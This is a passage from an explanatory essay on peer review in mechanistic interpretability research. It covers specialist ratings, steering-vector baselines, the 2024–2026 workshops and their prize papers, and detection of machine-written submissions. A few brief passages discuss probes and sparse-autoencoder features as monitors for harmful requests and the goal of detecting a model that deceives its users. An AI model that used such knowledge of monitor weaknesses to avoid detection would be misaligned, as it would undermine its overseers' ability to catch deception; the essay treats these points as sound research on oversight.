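| *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* | 7.5 | 1 out of 3 |
| *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | 6.6 | No number; "Probably bad" |

The first paper studies the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Rigg thought its methods and numbers were "nothing to write home about" but that it "nailed the novelty and relevance". The referees and the specialist may have seen the same weaknesses and weighed them differently. The specialist, not the conference, put novelty ahead of careful evidence.

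Rigg's ratings appear under the heading "How excited am I?" and were not presented as a measure of quality. Any number is a good sign, so the 1 in the second row is mild praise. Some of the comments are about fashion, and a paper can still be correct and useful after a field's attention has moved on. Rigg called a paper on how models learn from examples in their prompt "amazing, if only we still cared" about it, and marked down another because "circuit analysis is so 2023".

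The ratings weren't blind either. Rigg knew who had written 30 of the 97 papers, which are checked in the spreadsheet. These include 8 of the 11 papers rated 2 or higher and 10 of the 25 that got a lower number. Rigg had co-written the only paper with a full 3, which was about a type of network layer that researchers can analyze directly from its weights.

Favoritism is one possible explanation, and another is that good papers circulate more widely before a conference. The pattern still shows a drawback of expert reviewing, because in a small field the people best able to judge a paper often know its authors. A conference that looked for more expert referees would probably have to accept less anonymity.

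### Which objections need an outsider?

Readers cannot tell from scores why a referee was unconvinced. An objection reflects unfamiliarity with the field if the referee misunderstood a term or the purpose of the work. For example, a referee might reject a study of modular addition because the network is too small to be useful, when researchers chose a small one so that they could test every input.

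Other objections are about substance, and specialists raise them too. Rigg described one submission on how transformers learn to search as "still toy and not generalizable" and thought it should discuss a colleague's related work more. Rigg complained that another paper independently rederived an existing method without citing it. If an anonymous referee had written the same comments, the authors might have blamed ignorance of the field.

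The critical referee who improved the GPT-2 circuit paper in 2023 also objected to substance, and Chan, who helped write the rebuttal, agreed. A further example concerns baselines. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, proposed a cheap way to steer a language model. They run it on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations h₊ and h₋ at one layer. When the model then answers a user, they change its activation h at that layer to

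h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where c sets the strength. If "Love" produced (3, 1) and "Hate" produced (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), and with c = 3 the method would add (6, 0). The method needs no training and only one pair of prompts. It became one of the best-known steering techniques.

In an earlier abstract, Turner and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results, meaning the best anyone had achieved. In the version they prepared for ICLR 2025, they wrote that the method "does not achieve SOTA". They had by then compared it with newer methods on two sets of toxic text. One consists of prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and the other comes from /pol/, an internet forum known for abuse. Lower numbers are better throughout:

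| | Toxicity, standard prompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency, /pol/ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| Best rival | 0.090 | 0.205 | 18.7 |

Activation addition removed 20 percent of the toxicity on the standard prompts, compared with 29 percent for the best alternative. On /pol/ it removed 6 percent, compared with 37 percent, and made the text much less fluent. In a separate test of changing the sentiment of film reviews, it did better than simple prompting but worse than three other methods.

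Turner and colleagues explained that stronger methods had come out since their first tests, and that the results on /pol/ showed the advantage did not hold across datasets. They also softened a claim in an earlier summary that the method gave control without damaging the model's performance. The later abstract says only that it "sometimes" preserves performance on other tasks. It is unclear whether referees prompted either change. Gavin Leech, one of the authors, still lists the paper as a preprint, so ICLR probably did not accept it.

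A referee who doubted the original claims would have been right, and later research supports the same doubts about steering in general. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post, observes that steering methods are hard to compare because researchers usually test each one on datasets made for it and often skip common benchmarks. *Steering off Course* (2025), published at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, tested steering on many models and found that many did not improve and some got worse. A reviewer can ask for a comparison with other methods or a test on more models without a background in mechanistic interpretability.

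Specialists argue more convincingly that reviewers new to the field may miss a second explanation for a result, or an overstated claim like those in the two ICML papers on group multiplication. Inexpert reviewing can therefore make papers too easy to publish as well as too hard, although authors have little reason to complain when it helps them.

### Did the newer field overlook earlier research?

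Referees often ask authors to discuss more related work. Authors may suspect that the referee only wants to be cited, or doesn't understand what makes the new work different. Many academics who study language models think instead that the newer researchers did not know the field.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the two groups became separate. Research on interpreting neural networks grew quickly between 2015 and 2017. Natural language processing researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2018, and by July 2020 one of their main conferences had an interpretability track. Chris Olah's team introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in Distill in March 2020, and the work that followed developed largely outside these academic meetings.

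Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that people now give the term:

- research that explains a network through causal mechanisms in its internal components
- any research on a network's internals
- research by people who belong to the mechanistic interpretability community
- any research on interpreting AI, especially language models

Who counts as a qualified referee depends on how "mechanistic interpretability" is defined. If the term means the work of one community, few people were qualified in 2023 and most referees were outsiders. If it means research on a network's internals, conferences could draw on academics who had been doing it for years. A referee from that older group might look like an outsider to a paper's authors but know more than they did about earlier methods.

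There is some evidence for this argument. The GPT-2 circuit paper built on an earlier technique from Vig and colleagues, and activation addition also had precedents. Turner and colleagues cite image researchers who shifted activations along a "smiling" direction in 2016, and a 2022 study by Subramani and others that steered language models with vectors found by gradient descent. Turner and colleagues' contribution was to get the vectors without gradient descent. Readers can recognize that contribution only if the paper describes the earlier work, so a referee who asked for the comparison would have helped.

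A demand for causal evidence is a poor way to separate the newer community from everyone else, although its defenders can reply that they wanted to establish causes while much earlier research relied on probes. Causality is central to Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrowest technical definition, but that definition also covers causal work from outside the community, such as Vig's. Some researchers have proposed a stricter definition, under which an explanation must trace the complete path from a model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude Anthropic's work on induction heads, one of the community's best-known results.

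Authors could also influence who reviewed their work by choosing where to submit it. Reviewers at BlackboxNLP and the main language conferences were more likely to know the subject than those at general machine learning conferences such as ICLR and ICML. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that members of the mechanistic interpretability community nevertheless rarely attended the language venues, despite invitations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg did take their Othello paper to BlackboxNLP, where it fit well. However, a general conference reaches more people and usually does more for a career, and a study of an image classifier would be out of place at a language conference.

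### Why matching referees is getting harder

The shortage of reviewers affects every subject at these conferences. Submissions to ICLR rose by 47 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025. James Zou, who helped run the reviewing for ICLR 2025, wrote in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (2024) that the extra demand on reviewers often makes reviews inconsistent in quality.

Referees didn't become harsher overall as the number of submissions more than doubled. Paper Copilot lists nearly identical average scores for the three conferences from 2023 to 2025 (5.13, 5.11 and 5.12). But the average can stay stable even when individual reviews are bad, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low.

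Conferences match reviewers with papers using the reviewers' bids and stated expertise. At ICML in 2025, bidding ran from January 27 to 30, and full papers were not due until January 30, so reviewers had to choose mainly from titles and abstracts. Titles and abstracts are a weak guide in a field where words such as "feature" and "circuit" have special meanings. Someone who has worked on features in ordinary statistics might bid on a paper about sparse autoencoders and find out only later how different it is from their own work.

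In 2025, ICLR responded with an AI system that read reviews and suggested improvements to the reviewers. Zou said it was meant to make reviews more constructive and easier for authors to act on. Such a tool can prompt a reviewer to replace a vague complaint with a specific one, but the specific complaint can still rest on a misunderstanding.

NeurIPS gave area chairs a larger role in a 2026 trial, described in its *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026). Area chairs wrote a first meta-review before the authors responded, instead of waiting until the end. This could help with the disputes that interpretability authors complain about. If one referee has misunderstood a paper's aim and another has found a missing baseline, an area chair can tell the authors to focus their limited reply on the baseline. This only works if the area chair knows the field well enough to tell the two objections apart.

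## The first dedicated workshop, ICML 2024

A specialist workshop can avoid much of this matching problem because its organizers can recruit reviewers who already work on the subject. The first workshop devoted to mechanistic interpretability by name was a one-day event at ICML in Vienna on July 27, 2024.

The seven organizers were Fazl Barez (Oxford), Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin (Berkeley), Mor Geva (Tel Aviv University and Google), Max Tegmark (MIT), Atticus Geiger (the research group Pr(Ai)²R) and Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind). Nanda and Geiger had taken opposite sides in the dispute over patching subspaces. The organizers wrote in their call for papers (ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024) that much of the work still happened in "relatively disparate circles", with industry and academia each using slightly different notation and terminology. The organizers wanted to bring the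 two groups together.

They invited speakers from both. David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, had co-written the paper on editing facts in GPT, and Asma Ghandeharioun of Google had co-written the study showing that causal tracing did not predict where such edits work. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke remotely. The panel included Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, and Stella Biderman of the nonprofit EleutherAI, who co-wrote the coset paper.

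The workshop received 143 submissions, and that number more than doubled at each of the next two editions. It accepted 93, or 65 percent, while ICLR 2025 accepted about 32 percent. Workshops have a lower standard of proof, so the higher rate does not imply careless reviewing. But the reviewers had little time, since submissions were due on May 29 and authors learned the decisions on June 23.

### What the organizers asked for

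Authors could submit short papers of up to four pages or long ones of up to eight. Reviewing was double-blind, and reviewers did not have to read the appendices. The workshop was non-archival, so authors could submit papers under review elsewhere, but not papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. They could also present the same work at several workshops. Park and colleagues, who won first prize, also presented their paper at a second ICML workshop, on the theory of large models.

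Reviewers were to judge originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance. These criteria are close to those of a main conference, but the organizers also invited work that fits them awkwardly. Submissions could include "rigorous negative results", software, models, datasets, coding tutorials, position pieces and clear explanations of existing ideas. A good tutorial contains little original material, and the organizers did not explain how reviewers should score one.

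The organizers asked what mistakes past work had made and whether popular techniques produced illusions that nobody had noticed. They noted the criticism that researchers choose convenient toy tasks, and asked for cases where interpretability beats strong baselines such as fine-tuning in a "fair fight". Kantamneni and colleagues ran that kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders the following year.

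### The first prize and its missing baseline

The $1,000 first prize went to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024). A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation and a vector for that word. Park and colleagues used these word vectors to define vectors for concepts such as "animal" and "mammal". They proved that if such vectors exist, hierarchical relations between concepts appear as right angles between vectors. Intuitively, making a model more likely to mention an animal should not change the odds that the animal is a mammal rather than a bird.

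If the vector for "animal" is (1, 0) and the vector for "mammal" is (1, 1), subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 1), which is at right angles to "animal". Park and colleagues reported finding this geometry in Google's Gemma-2B, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

A forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with lists of unrelated words, including a list that began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These nonsense categories produced much the same geometry. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues explained why in a longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. The method first rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, which makes them closer to perpendicular. Random vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space like Gemma's are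 also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

Golechha and colleagues also invented a hierarchy. Take six words, a to f, whose vectors are all at right angles. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". Under the original definition, the concept vectors are

blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Their difference, lant − blegg, is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are at right angles even though the concepts mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues left out the factor of one third, which would make the product −2, but their conclusion is right.)

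Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and described new ones. When the group shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles remained, because every word in the narrower concept also belonged to the broader one. When they estimated the two concepts from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones, which is much better evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

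Park and colleagues presented the revised paper at ICLR 2025 as an oral, a tier that included 1.8 percent of submissions. ICLR also accepted the critique to its blog post track. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes a position between the two, concluding that hierarchical geometry is real and robust but arises from how often words appear near one another and doesn't require exact right angles.

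The workshop's reviewers probably knew the subject well, but the paper won without a random control. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that shuffled controls are standard in other disciplines, so a referee from outside the field might have been more likely to ask for one.

### Two ways to study what activations contain

Second prize went to Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) for *InversionView*, a method for reading the information in an activation. They train a second model to generate other inputs that give the network nearly the same activation, then look for what those inputs have in common. Suppose a network counts letters, and the generated inputs all contain three a's in different places. The activation then contains the number of a's but not their positions. Like a probe, the method does not show whether the network uses this information. NeurIPS published the paper in its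 main conference that year.

An honorable mention went to a paper that used models trained on board games to measure progress in dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Games are convenient for this because researchers know the true position after every move and can check a feature against it.

### Testing circuits against chance

Third prize went to Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) for *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Earlier papers had reported how much of a model's performance a circuit recovered, but a figure such as 87 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what a random circuit would score. Shi and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of connections between components and turned the usual criteria for judging one into statistical tests.

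Three tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about half the time. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins on between 40 and 60 percent of inputs.
- **Independence.** The researchers remove the circuit and score what is left of the model on each input. The null hypothesis is that these scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's. If both tend to do well on the same inputs, the remainder still contains relevant information.
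- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. To learn what removing a useless connection does, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those. The null hypothesis is that removing the real connection has a larger effect than removing at least 90 percent of the random ones.

In each test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so the circuit passes unless the data show otherwise. Shi and colleagues conceded that they had not studied how often the equivalence and independence tests would pass a bad circuit.

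They tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. The induction circuit completes repeated text, such as by predicting "ley" after "Durs" when "Dursley" appeared earlier. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The other two are in GPT-2 small. One handles the sentences about Mary and John, and the other completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

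| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The caption of the original table describes its check marks as rejected null hypotheses, which would reverse these results, but the text makes clear that they mean a pass.)

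The two circuits in GPT-2 failed every test. GPT-2 was the only one of the six models not built for research on small or artificial networks. Some of these failures were predictable. Wang and colleagues had reported that the Mary and John circuit produced a smaller average logit difference than the full model, so it probably scored lower than the model on most sentences. They had also claimed that every attention head mattered, but not that every connection did. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of that circuit's connections, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little loss.

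The equivalence test also has a weakness, since it counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every sentence would fail, but one with large errors in both directions could pass. An ICLR reviewer had found this second problem in the GPT-2 paper's averages.

Shi and colleagues' more flexible tests avoid this problem by squaring the gap on each input before averaging. In the **sufficiency** test, a circuit must match the model more closely than at least 90 percent of random circuits do. The Mary and John circuit and the later-year circuit passed even when the random circuits had 90 percent of the full model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits that had 30 percent of the connections.

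The **partial necessity** test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random connections came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. For both GPT-2 circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but only when the researchers replaced activations with ones from an altered sentence rather than setting them to zero. They concluded that removal tests alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

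These circuits are far from random but well short of the ideal. Readers of the original papers could not have learned this from a single percentage. Shi and colleagues also released software for running the tests, so that authors and referees could apply them to new circuits, but warned that a circuit's results can change with the experimental setup.

### Causes that patching can miss

The other honorable mention went to Mueller (2024) for *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, which examines the reasoning behind activation patching. Researchers who use patching usually assume that a component is a cause if changing it changes the result. Philosophers call this the counterfactual theory of causation and have known of problems with it for decades. Mueller argued that two of these problems affect interpretability.

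One problem is redundancy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would still have broken, and the same is true of Billy's, so by this reasoning neither throw caused the damage. Suppose a neuron B in a network computes

B = min(5, a₁ + a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are both 5. Switching off either input leaves B at 5, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will miss both. Switching off both reduces B to 0. Starting with both off and switching on either one raises B to 5. Mueller therefore recommended activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as switching them off where they are active.

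The backup heads in GPT-2 are a related case, since researchers had to disable the name movers to find them. Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown fully redundant components acting at the same time in a large language model. Usually the components' effects add up, and each can be detected. Mueller showed how patching could mislead researchers, but not how often it does.

The other problem is that causes do not always form chains. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have lived without it. The same can happen in a network where B = A and the output is B − A. Changing A changes B, and patching B alone changes the output, but changing A leaves the output at zero.

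A researcher who keeps only components that affect the output would discard A and never learn what produces B. Mueller found a real example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had mapped a circuit that continues numbered lists, in which a layer 3 feature for the next item in a sequence seemed to have no inputs. Mueller used their method to explain that feature's activation instead of the model's output, and found features for individual numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then for increasing lists.

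The search also found a feature for bracketed citations, which probably reflected the choice of texts. Including every such cause would make a circuit too large to understand, so Mueller suggested using more varied data and checking the results on separate datasets. Mueller also argued that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case a search that misses a few components to stay manageable would systematically hide those kinds.

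### Did the prizes favor checks or new methods?

Three of the five prize papers mainly evaluated existing methods or their assumptions. But the top two prizes, worth $1,500 of the $1,750 in prize money, went to a new theory of representation and a new method. The evaluation papers were also original, offering new tests, a new use of philosophical arguments or a new way to measure progress. None was a plain replication or a negative result about one popular technique. Five papers are weak evidence of what the judges valued, but the results are consistent with the call for papers, which listed originality and novelty first.

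### What BlackboxNLP already offered

The organizers called theirs the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability. It was the first with that name, but language researchers had held the BlackboxNLP workshop since 2018. The seventh BlackboxNLP took place in Miami in November 2024, and several of its papers had authors from the newer mechanistic interpretability community. Belinkov, Kim, Mueller and colleagues (2024) edited the *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop*.

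Nanda and Geiger co-wrote a BlackboxNLP paper reporting that language models represent positive and negative sentiment along a single direction. Removing that direction reduced accuracy on a sentiment test from 100 to 62 percent, where guessing would score 50. The proceedings also contain the Gemma Scope paper and work that checked existing methods. One such paper showed that a common way to measure a component's effect on the output can mislead researchers if later components erase what that component wrote.

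The ICML workshop was also new in inviting work on vision, audio, protein folding and reinforcement learning as well as language. It brought the subject to a general machine learning conference and gave researchers who had mostly published on forums and company websites a venue with anonymous reviewers.

BlackboxNLP publishes accepted papers in archival proceedings, so authors generally cannot submit the same paper to a main conference afterwards. The ICML workshop allowed this, and at least two of its five prize papers went on to main conferences. The disadvantage is that readers can easily miss the workshop version. Someone who looks up the first-prize paper today will probably find Park and colleagues' ICLR version, which includes controls that the prize-winning version lacked.

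## The second workshop, NeurIPS 2025

The second Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place at NeurIPS in San Diego on December 7, 2025. It received 320 submissions, up from 143 in 2024. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third edition, reports attendance of over 600.

NeurIPS lists twelve organizers, including Nanda, Geiger, Chan, Barez and Yin, who returned from the first workshop. Among the newcomers, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg had worked with Nanda on the correction to the Othello finding, and Sarah Wiegreffe had co-written the history of how the field grew apart from academic language research. Several organizers had published critiques of well-known results or had their own results criticized.

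During the same hours, NeurIPS held a workshop on "cognitive interpretability", which uses ideas from cognitive science to study model reasoning at a higher level than individual components. Its organizers also said that a separation between research communities was slowing the exchange of methods.

### What the rules asked of referees

In 2024, reviewers judged papers on originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance. In July 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked authors to argue convincingly that their paper furthers the field, meaning that it improves researchers' ability to understand a network through its internal states. A replication can meet that standard if its authors explain why the result needed checking.

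The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), which the organizers sent the day before the August 22 deadline, stressed these points:

- Authors could submit rigorous replications and critiques, as well as tools, datasets, educational materials and position pieces.
- Papers that clearly documented their strengths and weaknesses were welcome even if they reached no firm conclusion.
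- "Works that downplay or omit significant limitations will not be accepted."
- Reviewers would evaluate reproducibility, and the organizers strongly encouraged authors to release code, models and data.

The first workshop had already invited negative results. Replications are a broader category because they can be useful whether they succeed or fail. When one fails, a referee has to decide whether the original claim was wrong or the replicators made a mistake. This is easier if the same code also reproduced an undisputed result. Wu and colleagues' work on group multiplication is a good model because they repeated the coset paper's interventions on the original task before trying them on a task where the coset explanation could not apply.

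Organizers can invite replications, but a referee who finds a successful one dull can still say that it does not further the field. The organizers would then have to notice and overrule that judgment.

The rule on inconclusive work requires referees to distinguish a hard question from a weak experiment. Suppose a patch changes a model's answer on 12 of 20 prompts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, and running more prompts would narrow that range. If two explanations still fit the results after 2,000 prompts, the paper would be inconclusive for a better reason. A referee can usually tell from the paper which case applies.

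Rejection was a stated possible penalty only for breaking the rule on limitations. Reviewers can enforce that rule when the weakness is visible in the paper. For example, the ICLR reviewer of the GPT-2 circuit paper could see that the task definition did not match the measurement.

Referees have much less chance of catching something the authors never mention. Suppose a team tests an intervention at 12 layers, finds an effect at one and reports only that layer. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

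1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

The paper would look the same as one whose authors had chosen the layer in advance. A referee can ask for the results at every layer, but has to trust the authors to report them honestly.

Authors can also satisfy the rule superficially by listing harmless limitations, such as the small size of their model. The GPT-2 preprint had a paragraph on its general limitations, but ICLR's program chairs still asked for a more critical discussion.

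### How far can a referee check reproducibility?

The workshop did not require authors to release their code. For authors who chose to release it, the organizers recommended a service that hides their identity, because an ordinary repository link often contains an author's account name.

The main NeurIPS conference has a checklist that authors fill in themselves. One question is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers yes, points to its methods and results sections, and links to code and data. NeurIPS does not require code, but it requires some reasonable way to reproduce the work and warns authors that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably.

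A referee can check such an answer by reading the methods section for missing settings, or by opening the repository to see whether the code is there. Running the code takes longer and may require expensive hardware. It also shows only that the code produces the reported numbers, which will be wrong if a bug in the code affects them. The researchers who replicated *Toy Models of Superposition* avoided this problem by writing their own code, but that is too much to ask of a volunteer with several papers to review in a month.

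*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes that evaluators of interpretability research run the experiments rather than rely on the written account. Lan and colleagues argue that the field still has no standardized system for auditing experiments. Without one, two referees who both evaluate reproducibility may check different things. The workshop's rule probably did more to encourage authors to share code than to establish whether their results held up.

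### Where the reviewers came from

The organizers recruited reviewers through an open sign-up form. In August, they asked anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to review (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). They also asked first authors of submissions to review but, unlike ICLR, did not require it.

The reviewer pools for ICLR and the workshop probably had different weaknesses. One accepted paper on almost any machine learning subject can qualify someone to review for ICLR. The workshop sought reviewers who had written about mechanistic interpretability, but its appeal did not say that their work had to have been accepted at a conference. A student who had just finished a first paper on sparse autoencoders could volunteer, and would probably know the relevant baselines but might never have reviewed a paper.

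Relying on volunteers was also risky at this scale. At three reviews per paper, the 320 submissions would need 960 reviews. If every submission supplied one volunteer, each volunteer would have to review three papers. If only a quarter did, those 80 people would have 12 papers each unless others signed up. But people who choose to review may take more care than those who have to.

The workshop had two page limits, four and nine, and welcomed papers already under review at NeurIPS. The main conference also has a nine-page limit, so authors could submit the same manuscript to both and get reviews from specialists as well as from a broad pool of machine learning researchers.

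### Papers at the workshop

The public schedule gives little indication of how many replications the workshop accepted, because NeurIPS's *Posters (Session 2)* (2025) does not name any posters. In *Mechinterp Spotlight* (2025), an author announces that the organizers chose their paper with Jeremias Ferrao, Matthijs van der Lende and Clement Neo as a spotlight.

Four other papers from the workshop give some idea of its range. One tests a popular method, two propose explanations of how networks arrange features, and one is a benchmark. None is a replication, but the sample is small, and the same participant presented three of the four.

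*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests a popular method. If all the texts that activate a feature are about baseball, researchers will label it "baseball", but they don't know how many other texts about baseball fail to activate it.

To find out, the researchers had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then measured how often the feature activated on them. For example, if the model writes ten new texts about baseball and the feature activates on four, its sensitivity is 0.4. The method does not need a written description of the feature, so a bad label cannot lower the score. Poor imitations could still lower it, so people compared the texts and confirmed that the ones that failed to activate a feature did resemble the originals.

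Many features that seemed easy to interpret had low sensitivity. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, across seven variants of the method. Low sensitivity is a serious problem for using features as alarms, because a feature labeled "harmful request" could miss most harmful requests even if every text that activates it is harmful. The result fits *A is for Absorption*, which explained how a feature for words that start with S can fail to activate on "short".

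This is the kind of critical work the organizers wanted, but it also introduced a new measure, so it could have done well under the 2024 criteria too. A plain replication of someone else's experiment would be a better test of whether the new standards changed what referees accepted.

The other three papers appear in *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a participant's blog post. One argues that adversarial attacks exploit superposition, the overlap between a network's features. Suppose ten unrelated features each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction for "cat", and an attacker raises each by 0.3. The network's reading for "cat" then rises by

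10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6

although the image looks no more like a cat. If the features were all at right angles to "cat", the reading would not change.

This could explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since networks that arrange their features similarly would have similar overlaps. It could also explain why some classes are easier to attack than others. In 2019, Distill's commentators debated whether adversarial examples exploit real patterns or quirks of a classifier. On this paper's account, the features can be real while the attack exploits how the network packs them together.

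The participant's second paper examines how correlations in the training data affect the arrangement of overlapping features. It reports that these correlations can produce the ordered circles and clusters of related concepts that researchers have seen in language models. The months, for instance, might form a circle with December next to January. The dispute over the first-prize paper of 2024 was also about what such geometry reveals about meaning.

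The third, ContextBench, is a benchmark for methods that write inputs to activate a chosen feature or provoke a certain behavior. The inputs must be fluent, because gibberish might activate a feature strongly without showing when the feature matters in ordinary text.

### Full explanations or practical methods?

Much of the workshop's discussion was about the field's goals. Researchers with ambitious goals want to explain most or all of what a network computes. Pragmatists start with a practical problem, such as detecting a model that deceives its users, and choose the simplest method that helps.

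Google DeepMind's team had recently published an update favoring the practical approach. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and boring but work. Nanda wanted researchers to examine worrying behavior in real models and tell others whether to be concerned, using several methods that each add some confidence.

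The keynote speakers came from three organizations. In *Reflections on Interpretability*, Olah (2025) spoke remotely about Anthropic's interpretability work. In *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability*, Kim (2025) summarized 15 years of research in 15 minutes. A Pareto frontier is the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. A quick probe that detects a behavior and a laborious circuit analysis that explains it could both be on one. Schwettmann (2025), of the research organization Transluce, presented *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*.

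According to *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (2025), an attendee's account, the main talks either discussed the field's difficulties after Google DeepMind's update or offered a counterpoint or a way forward. The attendee found this very interesting but "not the most uplifting vision", and could not identify a prevailing view. Speakers twice mentioned singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its training loss, as an ambitious alternative. The attendee works on that theory, so was especially likely to notice these mentions.

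This disagreement also affects peer review. Suppose a probe detects harmful requests with 99 percent accuracy, but its authors cannot say how the model recognizes harm. A pragmatic referee would ask whether a simpler monitor works as well, while an ambitious one would ask what the probe reveals about the model's mechanism. They might also disagree about a circuit that explains part of a computation but has no practical use. Authors could argue that either result furthers the field, but the workshop's general standard left referees to decide how much to value each kind of progress.

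Lee and Arcuschin Moreno made the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches a central part of their plan for the third workshop.

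## The third workshop, ICML 2026: 801 submissions and machine-written papers

The third workshop, held at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, received 801 submissions, up from 320 seven months earlier and 143 in 2024. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno chaired its program with Andy Arditi. All three know the subject well, but they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims. Reviewers complained about spending time on low-effort papers written by AI. In August, the chairs published an analysis of how much of the text in the workshops' papers and reviews seemed to be written by language models.

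The chairs did not try to separate the effect of AI tools from the field's ordinary growth, but they found that submission habits had changed. Single-author papers rose from about 9 percent of submissions in 2024 to 24 percent, or roughly 200 papers, in 2026, and account for more than a quarter of the total increase. The share of submissions whose first author was also first author of another submission rose from 6 to 19 percent, and one person was first author of six.

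AI agents can now run experiments and draft a paper, so one person can produce several papers without co-authors. Looser rules may also have added some submissions. The 2026 workshop allowed papers that ICML's main conference had already accepted, according to *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), but the 2024 rules did not.

### How the chairs measured machine-written text

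The chairs ran every paper and review through Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for linguistic patterns typical of language models. They took their method and thresholds from NeurIPS, which had used the same version of Pangram to enforce a rule against machine-written papers in its 2026 position paper track. According to NeurIPS, Pangram divides a text into passages, by default of 250 to 350 words, and estimates the probability that each contains machine-written text. It flags passages with a probability above 0.75, and a paper's score is the percentage of its passages that are flagged.

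The score measures writing style, not who did the research. A paper written by a model would get a high score even if a scientist ran every experiment, and a study done entirely by an AI agent would get a low one if someone rewrote the text by hand.

Pangram seems to rarely flag ordinary human writing as machine-written. NeurIPS cited audits that put its false positive rate below 0.1 percent. It also ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, which predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50 percent or more. NeurIPS then had a language model proofread or lightly edit ten human-written passages, and Pangram flagged none of them. With a sample that small, though, a detector that wrongly flagged 20 percent of edited passages would still have about an 11 percent chance of flagging none (0.8¹⁰).

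Scores also depend on passage length. At the default length, 42.7 percent of the NeurIPS position papers scored 90 percent or more, compared with 12.7 percent when the passages were about 100 words. More machine-written text goes undetected in shorter passages, while in longer ones a few machine-written sentences can cause a whole page to be counted as machine-written. Comparisons between papers scored the same way are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

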